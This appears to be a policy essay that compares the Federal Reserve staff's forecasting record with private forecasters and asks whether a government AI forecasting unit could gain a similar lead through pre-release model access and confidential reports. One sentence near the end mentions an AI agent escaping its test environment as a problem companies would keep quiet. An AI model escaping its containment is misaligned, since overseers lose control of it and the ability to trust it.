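One question is whether official forecasters have ever known more than private ones. Romer and Romer's results from 1996 are the best evidence that they have, though IFP's case would be stronger if later studies had confirmed the size of the lead. Supporters of panels and markets can point out that the lead has since shrunk or vanished. The reasons for the change matter as much as its size. If private forecasters caught up because the Federal Reserve began to explain itself in public, then its staff did know something that the public learned only later.

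Even a large and lasting forecasting lead at the Federal Reserve might not carry over to AI. IFP could argue that a government's lead should be larger in AI, since AI companies hide more than statistical agencies do. But a government unit would see that hidden information only if the companies shared it, and CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary.

Outside forecasters' performance is the evidence people are most likely to misread. If panels and markets predict AI well, a government unit will struggle to add anything, and FAS's approach looks like good value. Poor predictions would fit both IFP's view that government must fill the gap and Cecchetti and Schoenholtz's view that AI is unpredictable. Comparing forecasters who have seen inside the AI companies with forecasters who have not would separate the two views. If the insiders do much better, access is worth obtaining. If they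 miss by just as much, a government unit with full access would probably miss too.

Political pressure may also distort government forecasts. The reported order to CAISI to stop publishing is one warning sign. The America First Policy Institute fears that a later administration would give CAISI political tasks, and wants Congress to write its duties into law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* supports a bill that would do so, the AI Security and Innovation Act, partly to protect the centre from political influence. If such pressure affects forecasts as well as budgets, a government unit could have better information than a panel and still publish worse forecasts. Panels also face pressure, since many AI experts work for AI companies.

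All three camps need someone to be able to check the forecasts. Supporters of a government unit would have to show that its forecasts improved on those already available. That takes dated numerical forecasts, a record of what outsiders were predicting at the time, and enough settled questions to rule out luck. The Federal Reserve built up such a record almost by accident, over several decades. The Pentagon's committee will report once, in January 2027, and disband eleven months later. If the public part of its report includes numerical forecasts of AI's trajectory for 2030, someone else will have to check them against what happens.

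## How much better central bank staff forecasts were, and when the lead shrank

In the 1970s and 1980s the Federal Reserve Board's staff forecast US inflation much better than private forecasters did. By the 2000s, private forecasters were slightly ahead on one common measure. Economists disagree about when the lead shrank and by how much, mostly because they have scored different years, price indexes and private forecasts.

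### The lead before 1992

Romer and Romer compared Greenbooks from November 1965 to December 1991 with each of the three private forecasts described earlier, separately at each horizon. For every horizon beyond the current quarter, the weight on the gap between the staff and the private forecast was typically between 1 and 1.5. A weight of 1 makes the private forecast redundant, and a higher weight puts the best guess beyond the staff's number. For example, if the private forecast is 5 percent and the staff's is 4, a weight of 1.5 gives 3.5 percent. According to Binder and Sekkel, the 2000 journal version of the paper found that the staff's mean squared errors were around 25 percent lower than the private forecasters' at most horizons.

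Romer and Romer then tested whether the result held up. The staff had done especially well in the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker was forcing inflation down and the staff correctly predicted a sharp fall that private forecasters did not. When Romer and Romer left out October 1979 to December 1984, the weight on the staff forecasts stayed around 1. They also put the staff at a disadvantage by comparing the previous month's Greenbook with the current month's private forecast, and the results changed little.

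In their most demanding check, the imaginary reader had two or three private forecasts at once. The staff's number added essentially nothing for the current quarter, but it had a weight of about 0.7 one quarter ahead and close to 1 at longer horizons. This check is the closest to the position of an official who can already read several outside forecasts of AI.

The staff's forecasts also helped predict GDP growth, even for the current quarter, but the weights on them varied much more. Some were well below 1, so a reader should have kept part of the private forecast, and others were well above 1.

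*The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process* (Sims, 2002) extended the comparison to 1995. It tested 68 quarters of Greenbook forecasts, starting in 1979, against the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the staff's large computer model and a naive forecast of no change. For inflation one quarter ahead, the root mean squared error was 0.91 percentage points for the staff and 1.02 for the survey. A year ahead, it was 1.16 for the staff and 1.54 for the survey, a gap more than three times as large.

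For GDP growth a year ahead, the errors were nearly the same, at 3.02 and 3.12. Sims calculated how long a record would have to be, if evidence kept accumulating at the same rate, before a standard test would reject the hypothesis that the two forecasters were equally good. It would take 12 quarters for inflation a year ahead, but 207 quarters, or more than fifty years, for growth. A government unit with a small advantage in forecasting something erratic would also need a very long record to show it, and would be unlikely to be funded for that long.

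The staff's judgemental forecasts also beat the staff's own model only narrowly, with an error of 1.16 against 1.24 for inflation a year ahead. On that evidence, it would take 243 quarters of forecasts to distinguish their accuracy statistically.

Sims also warned against reading too much into weights like Romer and Romer's. When he ran a similar regression for inflation a year ahead, the staff's forecast got a weight of 1.26 and the survey's got −0.49, although the two forecasts had a correlation of 0.95. Taken literally, the negative weight tells a reader to lean away from the survey. Such weights can arise when two forecasters share the same mistake in slightly different amounts. Suppose that both start from the best possible forecast $f^*$ and both overreact to some news $g$, the first by a little less than the second:

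$$f_1 = f^* + 1.00\,g, \qquad f_2 = f^* + 1.25\,g$$

The combination $5f_1 - 4f_2$ removes the mistake exactly, because $5 \times 1.00 - 4 \times 1.25 = 0$. The regression would therefore put a weight of 5 on the first forecaster and −4 on the second, although the first is only slightly better. A large weight on the staff's forecast is good evidence that it was useful to someone who had the private forecast, but poor evidence of how much more accurate the staff were. The forecast errors are a better guide to relative accuracy.

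### What changed in the 1990s

D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, reported that most of the Fed staff's lead over private forecasters, which Sims had confirmed six years earlier, was gone. The Great Moderation is the period from the mid-1980s when output and inflation became much steadier. D'Agostino and Whelan split their data at the end of 1991, where Romer and Romer's had stopped, and added the ten years to 2001. They compared the Fed's forecasts with the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters and measured inflation with the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the country produces.

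The weight on the staff's forecast of inflation a year ahead fell from 1.57 in the first period to 0.28 in the second, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The weight on their forecast of current-quarter inflation rose from 0.63 to 0.71. The staff's forecasts of growth a year ahead did even worse, with a mean squared error in the second period 29 percent higher than that of a naive rule that predicted the past average growth rate.

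Both the staff and the private forecasters did worse relative to naive rules in the second period than in the first. For inflation, D'Agostino and Whelan used the rule that inflation in the coming year will equal inflation over the past year. In the first period, the staff's mean squared error a year ahead was 38 percent of the rule's, and the private forecasters' was 62 percent. In the second period, the staff's was 76 percent and the private forecasters' was 118 percent, so the rule was more accurate than the private forecasters.

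D'Agostino and Whelan did not emphasise that the staff's proportional lead in accuracy barely changed between the two periods, even though its weight in the regression collapsed. Those percentages put the staff's mean squared error 39 percent below the survey's in the first period (38 against 62) and 36 percent below it in the second (76 against 118).

Other economists who measured errors directly found the same thing. Gamber and Smith (2009), in *Are the Fed's Inflation Forecasts Still Superior to the Private Sector's?*, concluded that the staff's errors were still significantly smaller, although the gap had narrowed considerably since the mid-1980s and especially after 1994. Hubert (2014), in *Revisiting the Greenbook's Relative Forecasting Performance*, ran both tests on the same forecasts. For 1992 to 2001, the staff's mean squared error a year ahead was 0.75 and the survey's was 1.30,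 a gap that would arise by chance about twice in a thousand trials. The regression for the same years put a weight of 0.39 on the staff's forecast, but the standard error was 0.48, so the plausible range ran from about −0.6 to 1.3. That range includes both 0, which would mean ignoring the staff's forecast, and 1, which would mean relying on it alone.

Hubert attributed this to the short sample and stable inflation. A regression can identify the better forecaster from periods when inflation moved and one forecaster predicted the move, and the 1990s had few of these. The regression's constant may be a second reason, because it removes any steady bias from the forecasts. If the survey was half a point too high every quarter, its mean squared error would rise, but the regression would subtract the half point and compare only what was left. An official in 1995 did not know the size of the bias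 and could not subtract it, so the direct comparison of errors better reflects what the staff's forecast was worth at the time.

The lead did shrink in absolute terms, which is what matters for setting interest rates. The gap between the two mean squared errors fell from about 1.6 in D'Agostino and Whelan's first period to about 0.4 in the second. A 36 percent advantage is less useful when the competing forecasts are seldom far wrong.

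Later studies used tests that let the lead vary over time. El-Shagi, Giesen and Jung (2012, *Does Central Bank Staff Beat Private Forecasters?*) studied US forecasts from 1968 to 2006. Over the whole period, the weight on the staff's inflation forecast was between 1.1 and 1.7 for every horizon beyond the current quarter, as Romer and Romer would have expected. But when they moved a window of just under six years through the data, they found that the strong average came from the 1970s and early 1980s, with no meaningful difference between the staff and the survey from about 1985 on.

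Binder and Sekkel report that Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2020) found the staff's information advantage had disappeared in recent years for every variable and horizon they tested. However, Paul (2019), using forecasts up to 2013, found that staff forecasts were as accurate as Blue Chip's at short horizons and more accurate at longer ones.

### The Dallas Fed's comparison of 1980 to 2019

The longest recent comparison is *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (2026), by Chudik and Martínez García, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They scored 318 Greenbooks and Tealbooks, from July 1980 to December 2019, against the Blue Chip consensus from the same month. Both predicted the rise over the next four quarters in the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the prices households pay.

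The staff's mean squared error was 1.63, about 3 percent higher than Blue Chip's 1.58, even though Blue Chip often came out a few days before the staff finished, which should have helped the staff slightly. The simple average of the two forecasts had a mean squared error of 1.54.

These three numbers are enough to work out how alike the mistakes were. The squared error of an average depends on the two forecasters' own squared errors and on the average product of their errors, $c$:

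$$1.54 = \frac{1.63 + 1.58 + 2c}{4}$$

This gives $c \approx 1.48$, and dividing by $\sqrt{1.63 \times 1.58}$ gives a correlation of about 0.92 (counting any shared bias as part of the correlation). The best weights over the whole period were then about 0.4 on the staff's forecast and 0.6 on Blue Chip's. These are almost the same weights as in the earlier invented example of a panel and a government unit. The best combination there cut the panel's mean squared error by 17 percent, but here it cuts Blue Chip's by less than 3 percent, because the errors in the invented example had a correlation of only 0.5.

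That average covers two different periods. Chudik and Martínez García also calculated mean squared errors over the latest 100 forecasts at each date, and found that the staff did better in the early part of the record but Blue Chip was generally ahead from the early 2000s. A hundred forecasts take more than twelve years to accumulate, so this method cannot date the change precisely, and a few bad forecasts can affect the results for a decade. The staff's response to the deflation scare of the early 2000s, when officials worried that prices would start to fall, may be an example. Some staff forecasts moved well away from Blue Chip's, but inflation did not move the same way.

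Chudik and Martínez García noticed that Blue Chip's forecasts generally moved smoothly and stayed close to recent inflation, while the staff were more willing to predict a departure from it. That willingness improves accuracy when inflation is about to change course, as in Volcker's time, but reduces it otherwise.

The size and direction of the misses also matter. This table shows the errors in percentage points. A positive number means inflation came in above the forecast.

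| Forecast | 5th percentile of errors | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | −2.63 | −1.84 | 1.61 | 2.17 |
| Blue Chip | −2.61 | −2.04 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Average of the two | −2.51 | −1.93 | 1.32 | 1.87 |

Inflation exceeded the staff's forecast by at least 2.17 percentage points in 5% of cases, and Blue Chip's by at least 1.60 points in 5% of cases. When inflation came in below forecast, the two had about equal errors at the 5th percentile, and the staff's were slightly smaller at the 10th. This doesn't fit well with the evidence, mentioned earlier, that the Federal Reserve fears high inflation more than low. Staff who raised their forecasts for that reason should have had fewer large underpredictions than Blue Chip.

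An AI forecasting unit would probably exist mainly to avoid missing dangerous capabilities that arrive earlier than anyone planned for. Its average score could match an outside panel's even if it missed more of these early arrivals, so evaluators should look at them separately.

Before this comparison, studies had mostly found a lead that was smaller than Romer and Romer's but still there. In 2009, for example, Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright tested the Greenbook against alternative forecasts built from a large set of data available at each date. According to Chudik and Martínez García, the test largely confirmed that the staff's forecasts were close to the best achievable, with a modest and variable advantage for inflation.

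### Why the studies disagree

Squaring Sims's errors and multiplying out D'Agostino and Whelan's percentages puts most of these results on the same scale. The table shows mean squared errors for year-ahead inflation forecasts.

| Study | Years | Price index | Private forecast | Staff | Private | Staff as share of private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Agostino and Whelan | 1974–91 | GDP deflator | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.5 | 4.0 | 61% |
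| Sims | 1979–95 | GDP deflator | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.35 | 2.37 | 57% |
| D'Agostino and Whelan | 1992–2001 | GDP deflator | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.7 | 1.1 | 64% |
| Hubert | 1992–2001 | GDP deflator | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.75 | 1.30 | 57% |
| Hubert | 1992–2001 | CPI | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 3.59 | 3.82 | 94% |
| Chudik and Martínez García | 1980–2019 | CPI | Blue Chip | 1.63 | 1.58 | 103% |

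The fourth and fifth rows differ only in the price index, and the staff were far ahead of private forecasters on the GDP deflator but barely ahead on the CPI. Hubert suggested that private forecasters may have been watching consumer prices most closely in those years. Part of the apparent decline in the staff's lead between Sims and the Dallas Fed may therefore be due to the change of index. That cannot explain all of the decline, because Chudik and Martínez García found that the ranking reversed within a single series of CPI forecasts.

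(The errors in the last row are smaller than Hubert's for the CPI because Chudik and Martínez García scored inflation over a whole year, while the others scored a single quarter one year away. Single quarters jump around more.)

A government unit could find the same pattern in AI. Outside forecasters are likely to be good at questions their audience follows, such as scores on well-known tests, and weaker on questions with no paying readers. The unit would have a small lead or none on the popular questions, but it might be far ahead on questions such as how quickly hospitals or power companies can fix a newly found software flaw.

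The choice of years matters just as much. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found in 2001 that the Greenbook predicted inflation no better than the naive rule that it will match last year's. Sims showed that this came entirely from starting their data in 1984. He reproduced their result for 1984 to 1995, but with data starting in 1979, when inflation was rising and falling quickly, the naive rule did substantially worse than every other forecast he had.

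The studies also seem to contradict each other on forecast horizon. Sims and Hubert found that the staff's lead grew with the horizon, while D'Agostino and Whelan concluded from regressions that it remained only at very short horizons. But in their results for 1992 to 2001, the staff's mean squared error was 27 percent lower than the survey's for the current quarter and 36 percent lower a year ahead. Their disagreement with Hubert is mostly about which test to trust. The regression weight on a nowcast is easier to estimate than the weight on a year-ahead forecast, because the nowcast still explained about half of the movement in inflation in those years, while the staff's and the survey's year-ahead forecasts together explained a tenth.

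The disagreement about output has more to do with recessions. Romer and Romer found that the staff forecast growth better, and El-Shagi and colleagues found that the staff's growth forecasts added information to the survey's in data that began in 1968. Sims and Hubert found almost no lead in data that began in 1979 and 1981. Kishor (2010), in *The Superiority of Greenbook Forecasts and the Role of Recessions*, found that the staff's advantage in forecasting real activity came from recessions. When he excluded recessions from the years before 1992, the advantage disappeared, and in some cases private forecasters did better. An evaluation that starts in 1981 leaves out the deep recession of 1973 to 1975 and the short one of 1980.

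### Central banks outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is thinner, and it mostly suggests that staff and private forecasts were about equally accurate. El-Shagi and colleagues compared European Central Bank staff forecasts from 2000 to 2012 with the bank's survey of private forecasters. When the two were combined to predict inflation in the current year, the staff forecast had a weight of 0.92 and the survey had essentially none. For the following year, the staff's weight was 0.32, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the two forecasts together explained only 4 percent of the variation in inflation. The second result is weak evidence either way because it rests on fewer than forty observations, several of them from the financial crisis. Binder and Sekkel cite a later study, covering 2010 to 2018, in which the bank's forecasts of growth and inflation performed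 about as well as private ones.

Coroneo found the Bank of England's inflation forecasts comparable to those of professional forecasters. Binder and Sekkel report that the Bank's own evaluators found its forecasts of inflation and growth one year ahead beat those of most individual firms in a private survey. Both findings can be true because an average of many forecasts usually beats most of the forecasts in it, so the Bank could beat most firms and still be no better than their average. Two years ahead, the Bank's forecasts tended to be less accurate than those of most firms.

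Canada and Sweden are exceptions. The Bank of Canada's staff outperformed private forecasters from 1994 to 2015, especially on GDP growth. A study of Britain, Canada, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland from 1999 to 2013 found that only Sweden's central bank made more accurate forecasts than private forecasters. The results for Canada differ because one study scored the staff's confidential forecasts and the other scored forecasts that the central banks had made public.

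### Why the lead shrank

Economists have offered three main explanations, and they would mean different things for a new AI forecasting unit.

Inflation became calmer, which left less to predict. D'Agostino and Whelan measured how much of inflation's deviation from its average carries over from one quarter to the next. Before 1992 the figure was 0.84, so if inflation was one point above its average, about half a point of the excess remained a year later ($0.84^4 \approx 0.50$). After 1992 the figure was 0.32, and about a hundredth of a point remained. A skilled analyst who spotted a rise in inflation early could once get the following year right. By the 1990s most such rises faded within a year, so spotting one early did little to improve the forecast.

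Other evidence also shows that the staff's advantage was greatest in turbulent periods. El-Shagi and colleagues found that the staff's inflation forecasts beyond the current quarter did better, relative to the survey, when private forecasters disagreed widely. But calmer conditions cannot fully explain why the lead shrank. According to Chudik and Martínez García, forecast errors have grown since the 2008 financial crisis to levels last seen in the early 1990s, and the staff did not regain their lead. Perhaps the new errors came from events nobody could foresee, most obviously swings in oil prices. El-Shagi and colleagues found that swings in oil and commodity prices gave neither the staff nor private forecasters an advantage.

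This explanation implies that an AI unit should expect to add most when AI progress changes speed. While progress is steady, extending the trend will be as hard to beat as using the previous year's inflation rate as a forecast was in the 1990s. A unit could look useless for five years and then justify its whole budget in a single year. Scoring it only over the steady years would repeat Atkeson and Ohanian's mistake of starting in 1984.

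The second explanation is that the Federal Reserve became more open. Until February 1994 it did not announce its interest-rate decisions, and traders had to infer them from the money markets. It then began to issue statements after rate changes and later published its target and its view of the economy. D'Agostino and Whelan think private forecasters used this information to learn how the Federal Reserve saw the economy. They also point to credibility, since an insider in the 1970s might have known better than an outsider how much inflation the committee would tolerate, but by the late 1990s everyone expected it to keep inflation near 2 percent. Gamber and Smith's finding that the gap narrowed most after 1994 fits this timing, and Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan also link the loss of the lead to better communication.

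The European Central Bank seems to offer a test of this idea, because it publishes its staff forecasts within weeks while the Federal Reserve keeps its own confidential for five years. El-Shagi and colleagues suggest that private forecasters build the published numbers into their own, which would explain why the European staff have no lead in forecasts for the following year. But Sweden's central bank also publishes its forecasts, and it beat private forecasters. Although the dates fit the openness explanation well, the comparison between countries does not settle it.

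If openness caused the lead to shrink, a unit that publishes good forecasts should expect its measured advantage to shrink too. Outsiders would copy what was useful and improve their own forecasts, and Romer and Romer's regression would then give the unit a weight near zero, the same as it would give a unit that knew nothing. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need to know what outsiders were predicting just before each publication.

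A third explanation is that private forecasters got better. El-Shagi and colleagues point out that since the mid-1980s private forecasters have adopted modern models, spent heavily on research and shared more of their results. This is plausible, but the 1990s offer little support for it. Improving forecasters should have gained on the naive rule, but D'Agostino and Whelan found private forecasters falling behind it. The explanation is more plausible after 2000, when Blue Chip's consumer price forecasts became more accurate than the staff's, although the staff's misjudgement of the deflation scare could account for some of that.

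AI forecasting is a young field, and outsiders are likely to improve faster than Blue Chip's economists did because they are starting from less. A government unit's early lead could be short-lived. The Federal Reserve's staff lost their lead around 1985 by the strictest reading of the record, and kept it into the 2000s by the most generous. But the first study to report a decline, of those Binder and Sekkel cite, appeared in 2008, and officials relied on the staff's forecasts throughout. A legislature that sets up an AI unit could order a comparison with outside forecasts every few years. If the unit's forecasts are no longer more accurate, it could average them with the outside forecasts, as Chudik and Martínez García recommend, or spend the money on questions that outsiders neglect.

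## Where the staff's lead came from, and whether an AI unit would have one

Several advantages could explain the Federal Reserve staff's lead, and an AI unit could copy only some of them. Hubert lists the main ones. The staff may have had a clearer view of the current economy because they had more people and more detailed data than a private firm. They may have used confidential information from the banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. They had a better idea than outsiders of what the committee would do with interest rates. Or they may just have been better at forecasting from the same public figures as everyone else.

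### Reading the present more accurately

The staff put a lot of work into their nowcast. According to Sims, about four people first set the "top line", meaning GDP growth and a few financial variables, including the interest rate that the committee controls. Specialists then forecast their own sectors, often with small models more sophisticated than the matching equations in the staff's main model. The staff feed these forecasts into the main model, and where the two disagree, they adjust one or the other, or the top line.

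If this work had produced the lead, the staff's advantage should have been largest for the current quarter and shrunk at longer horizons, as new events made the starting point matter less. For inflation, Sims found roughly the opposite. The table gives root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for forecasts made from 1979 to 1995.

| Forecaster | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
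|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.54 |

The staff estimated current inflation less accurately than the survey but forecast the following quarters much better. Sims scored both against figures that statisticians had revised years later, which neither was trying to predict, so the current-quarter comparison may be unfair to one of them. The staff's nowcasts also did better in the 1990s. Even so, a good estimate of current inflation doesn't explain well why the staff's lead was small one quarter ahead and large three quarters ahead.

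Hubert tested the same idea by comparing each survey with the previous quarter's Greenbook, which gave the private forecasters an extra quarter of news. For inflation one quarter ahead, this was enough to give the survey slightly more weight than the staff forecast (0.60 against 0.48). For inflation a year ahead, the older Greenbook still had a weight of 0.97, against 0.07 for the survey.

For growth, however, Faust and Wright found in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset* that once they allowed for the staff's better estimate of the current state of the economy (the nowcast), the Greenbook had little advantage over a rule that projects growth from past growth. This suggests that nearly all of the staff's lead on growth came from the nowcast.

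The San Francisco Fed's *Does the Fed Know More about the Economy?* (2019) reports almost the opposite. Staff forecasts did little to improve commercial forecasts of the near term, but they substantially improved those of growth a year or more ahead. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Faust and Wright compared the staff with mechanical rules and the San Francisco Fed compared them with professionals. Professionals may assess current conditions about as well as the staff do, whereas simple rules include no such assessment. Central Banking's *Fed paper finds ways to boost forecast performance* summarises supporting evidence from two Federal Reserve economists, Fulton and Hubrich, who found that the large body of information available to both staff and professional forecasters improved inflation forecasts most at short horizons.

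An AI unit's nowcast would estimate what the best models can do today, which also takes work. IFP points out that a model's score depends increasingly on the software around it, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up that gets the best out of it. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, since the model may have reached the right answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty. A unit with patient staff could therefore know more about a model than its published scores show.

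But METR and other private groups do the same work on models that anyone can use. When the staff estimate this quarter's inflation, nobody has the true figure yet, whereas the company that built the strongest AI model has already tested it and keeps some of the results to itself. A government can learn more by getting access to such models than by studying the public ones more skilfully.

### Access to models before release

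So far governments have obtained this access through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it and the British institute jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Neither institute had the legal power to demand a model. IFP's plan for a much larger CAISI still assumes that the institute would test private models only where it has agreements with the companies.

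A test shortly before release comes late in a model's development. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-4 that the model had finished training in August 2022, seven months before its public release in March 2023. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything with that ability for several months. These two cases don't establish a typical interval, and companies seldom say when a model finished training.

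A simple calculation gives an upper limit on how much early access would improve a forecast. Suppose we measure the ability of the best public model on a scale where steady progress is a straight line, such as the logarithm of METR's task length. Suppose also that a unit sees every model $L$ months before the public does, and that the unit and an outside forecaster both predict the ability of the best public model $h$ months from now. The outsider faces $h$ months of surprises, while the unit faces only $h - L$ because it has already seen what the public will get over the next $L$ months.

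If each month's surprise is a one-off jump or shortfall with variance $\sigma^2$, after which progress resumes its old pace, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{outsider} = h\sigma^2, \qquad \text{unit} = (h-L)\sigma^2$$

and the unit's is lower by the fraction $L/h$.

Access is worth more if the surprises change the pace of progress, because a change of pace in the first month affects every month after it. With $\tau^2$ as the variance of the monthly change of pace, the errors become

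$$\text{outsider} = \tau^2(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + h^2), \qquad \text{unit} = \tau^2(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + (h-L)^2)$$

The table shows how far access would reduce the mean squared error, in percent.

| Access before release | One-off surprises, 12 months ahead | 24 months | 48 months | Changes of pace, 12 months ahead | 24 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 4 | 2 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
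| 3 months | 25 | 13 | 6 | 56 | 32 | 17 |
| 6 months | 50 | 25 | 13 | 86 | 57 | 33 |

For comparison, in Hubert's figures for 1974 to 2001, the staff's mean squared error for inflation a year ahead was 33 to 39 percent lower than the survey's, depending on whether he scored the forecasts against early or revised data. An AI unit that saw models a month before release would not come near that reduction when forecasting two years ahead, even if changes of pace were the only source of error, though one that saw them six months before release might. Real gains would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the unit measures ability perfectly and can recognise a change of pace from a single reading. In practice, one strong model might be a lucky jump or the start of faster progress, and nobody could tell which for months.

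Based on the arithmetic, a unit should probably negotiate for earlier access before it spends more on better tests. Regular reports on models still in training would improve its forecasts more than a thorough examination in the final weeks.

Late access can still be useful. A few weeks' notice that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws would let banks and power companies start patching, even if it didn't improve forecasts for 2029.

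### When a company holds something back

The table also assumes that every company shares its models. Suppose instead that five companies are equally likely to hold the strongest unreleased model, and only four show theirs to the unit. The unit's estimate of the frontier will be right four times in five and too low otherwise. If the hidden model is six months ahead of the rest when it is the strongest, the average error is only 1.2 months of progress, which would look respectable in a published record. But every error would mean that a capability arrived earlier than the unit had said, which is the mistake it was set up to avoid. The chance that the strongest model is hidden is probably higher than one in five, because a company that has just made a breakthrough has the most to lose by showing it.

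A refusal can itself be informative, but only if the unit knows the model exists. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, a threshold of computing used in training, which the Act set at $10^{25}$ operations. Companies plan the computing for a large model well in advance, so the notice may arrive before training has finished. But the notice doesn't describe what the model can do, and the requirement now covers every leading developer's main models, so a regulator wouldn't learn from it whether the model is unusual.

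In the United States, companies may do more of the checking themselves. The White House has made an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation also ran the tests, a government unit would get its information second-hand, from a body the companies control.

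### Confidential information from bank examiners

The Federal Reserve examines many American banks and receives other regulators' reports on the rest. Examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity (CAMEL). A 5 means they see a high probability of failure. Widespread trouble at banks can be an early sign of a weakening economy and can also weaken it, because troubled banks lend less. The ratings are secret because news of a 5 could start a run on the bank.

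Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999), in *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, tested whether the ratings would have helped forecasters. They collected forecasts of unemployment and inflation from three private sources and the Greenbook, and found that the share of bank assets held by banks rated 5 predicted the errors. For each extra percentage point in that share, unemployment a year ahead came out more than a quarter of a point higher than forecast, and inflation came out 1.33 points lower. Public figures on banks' health, such as capital and bad loans, added almost nothing, presumably because forecasters had already taken them into account. Only one of their 40 estimated effects was distinguishable from zero.

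The Greenbook contained the same errors as the private forecasts. The Federal Reserve shared the ratings only with those who needed to know them, and most of the staff who wrote the Greenbook were not among them. The ratings therefore cannot explain the staff's lead, although using them would have increased it.

Committee members did know about the banks, and they voted accordingly. Peek and colleagues estimate that as the share of assets in banks rated 5 rose from 0.3 to 1.9 percent, the probability that a member would vote to raise interest rates fell from nearly 40 percent to under 10 percent, and the probability of a vote to cut them rose from under 5 percent to 23 percent. The pattern held when they left out 1988 to 1991, the worst years for banks. The secret information improved the decisions but didn't enter the forecast, so a researcher who scored only the Greenbook would have concluded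 that bank supervision contributed nothing.

AI companies now have to report some of their secrets too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also requires them to report serious safety incidents, and it exempts those reports from public-records requests. New York and the European Union have their own incident-reporting rules. The California summaries are probably the closest thing to an examiner's file that a government receives on AI, because they cover models the public may not have.

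Developers' risk assessments and incident reports are much weaker evidence than bank ratings. Examiners go into a bank and look at its loans, but a developer writes its own risk assessment. There are thousands of banks, and Peek and colleagues had ratings going back to 1978, so they could estimate what a one-point rise meant for unemployment. Nobody can do that with a year or two of reports from a few companies. An incident report also mainly describes how a system failed, and forecasters have no established way to use that to predict what next year's systems will be able to do.

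Even bank ratings needed interpreting. Peek and colleagues suspected that regulators hesitated to give the largest banks a 5, so they added the share of assets at the largest banks rated 4. That share also predicted errors in inflation forecasts, which suggests that some of those 4s should have been 5s. Peek and colleagues argue that the Federal Reserve might have missed this if another agency had only sent it a table of ratings. An AI unit that received companies' reports but never tested a model itself would have the same difficulty.

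Who receives the reports matters as much as what is in them. California's reports go to a state office that has no forecasters. The process that President Trump ordered for measuring models' cyberattack abilities is classified, as are intelligence reports on foreign developers. The Greenbook staff were better placed, since they worked for the institution that had the ratings, but they still could not use them.

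*Does the Federal Reserve Possess An Exploitable Informational Advantage?* (1999), by the same three economists, examined how long the advantage lasted. Interest rates work slowly, so a central bank gains little from information that everyone learns two months later. The paper found that the ratings still improved forecasts a year after examiners had gathered the information. The useful ratings were those of troubled banks that survived and whose shares were not publicly traded. Shareholders and securities regulators make listed banks disclose their problems. A small private bank faces less pressure to disclose because its owners usually work there and already know about the problems, and its insured depositors have little reason to care.

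AI companies' secrets probably also vary in how long they last. A company raising money or hiring will want to announce an impressive result, so the government's head start on good news may be short. The company has no such incentive to publicise a safety test that went badly or an agent that escaped its test environment. A unit's lasting advantage would therefore be knowing about problems, so it would do better on questions about accidents and misuse than on questions about benchmark scores.

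In *Using Bank Supervisory Data to Improve Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Peek, Rosengren and Tootell suggest that the Federal Reserve could publish supervisory data added up across banks, which would help private forecasters without exposing any one bank. This would be hard to copy in AI. There are only about half a dozen leading developers, so each could subtract its own figures from the total and make a good guess at its rivals'.

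Foreign intelligence is the information outsiders are least able to get. IFP wants a fully funded CAISI to help intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI projects. It also wants CAISI to help set up a centre where banks, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure would report AI-enabled attacks, so that the government could warn the others. Intelligence about a Chinese laboratory could give a unit a lead until the laboratory released its model, since anyone can download and test many Chinese models for free. But a forecast that relied on intelligence would have to be secret, so outside researchers could not score it for years.

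### Knowing the next policy decision

The Greenbook is a conditional forecast. Its authors assume a path for the interest rate that the committee sets, and predict what will happen to the economy if the rate follows it. Private forecasters have to guess the path as well as its effects. If the staff's assumption reflects what the committee really intends, the staff have an advantage that has nothing to do with skill:

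$$f_{\text{staff}} = f_{\text{no path}} + w\,(r - \hat{r})$$

Here $f_{\text{no path}}$ is the forecast the staff would make without knowing the path, $r$ is the interest rate on their assumed path, $\hat{r}$ is the rate anyone would expect from public data, and $w$ is the effect on inflation of raising the interest rate by one point. In an invented example where $w$ is −0.3 and the committee plans rates two points higher than the public expects, knowing this lowers the staff's inflation forecast by 0.6 points.

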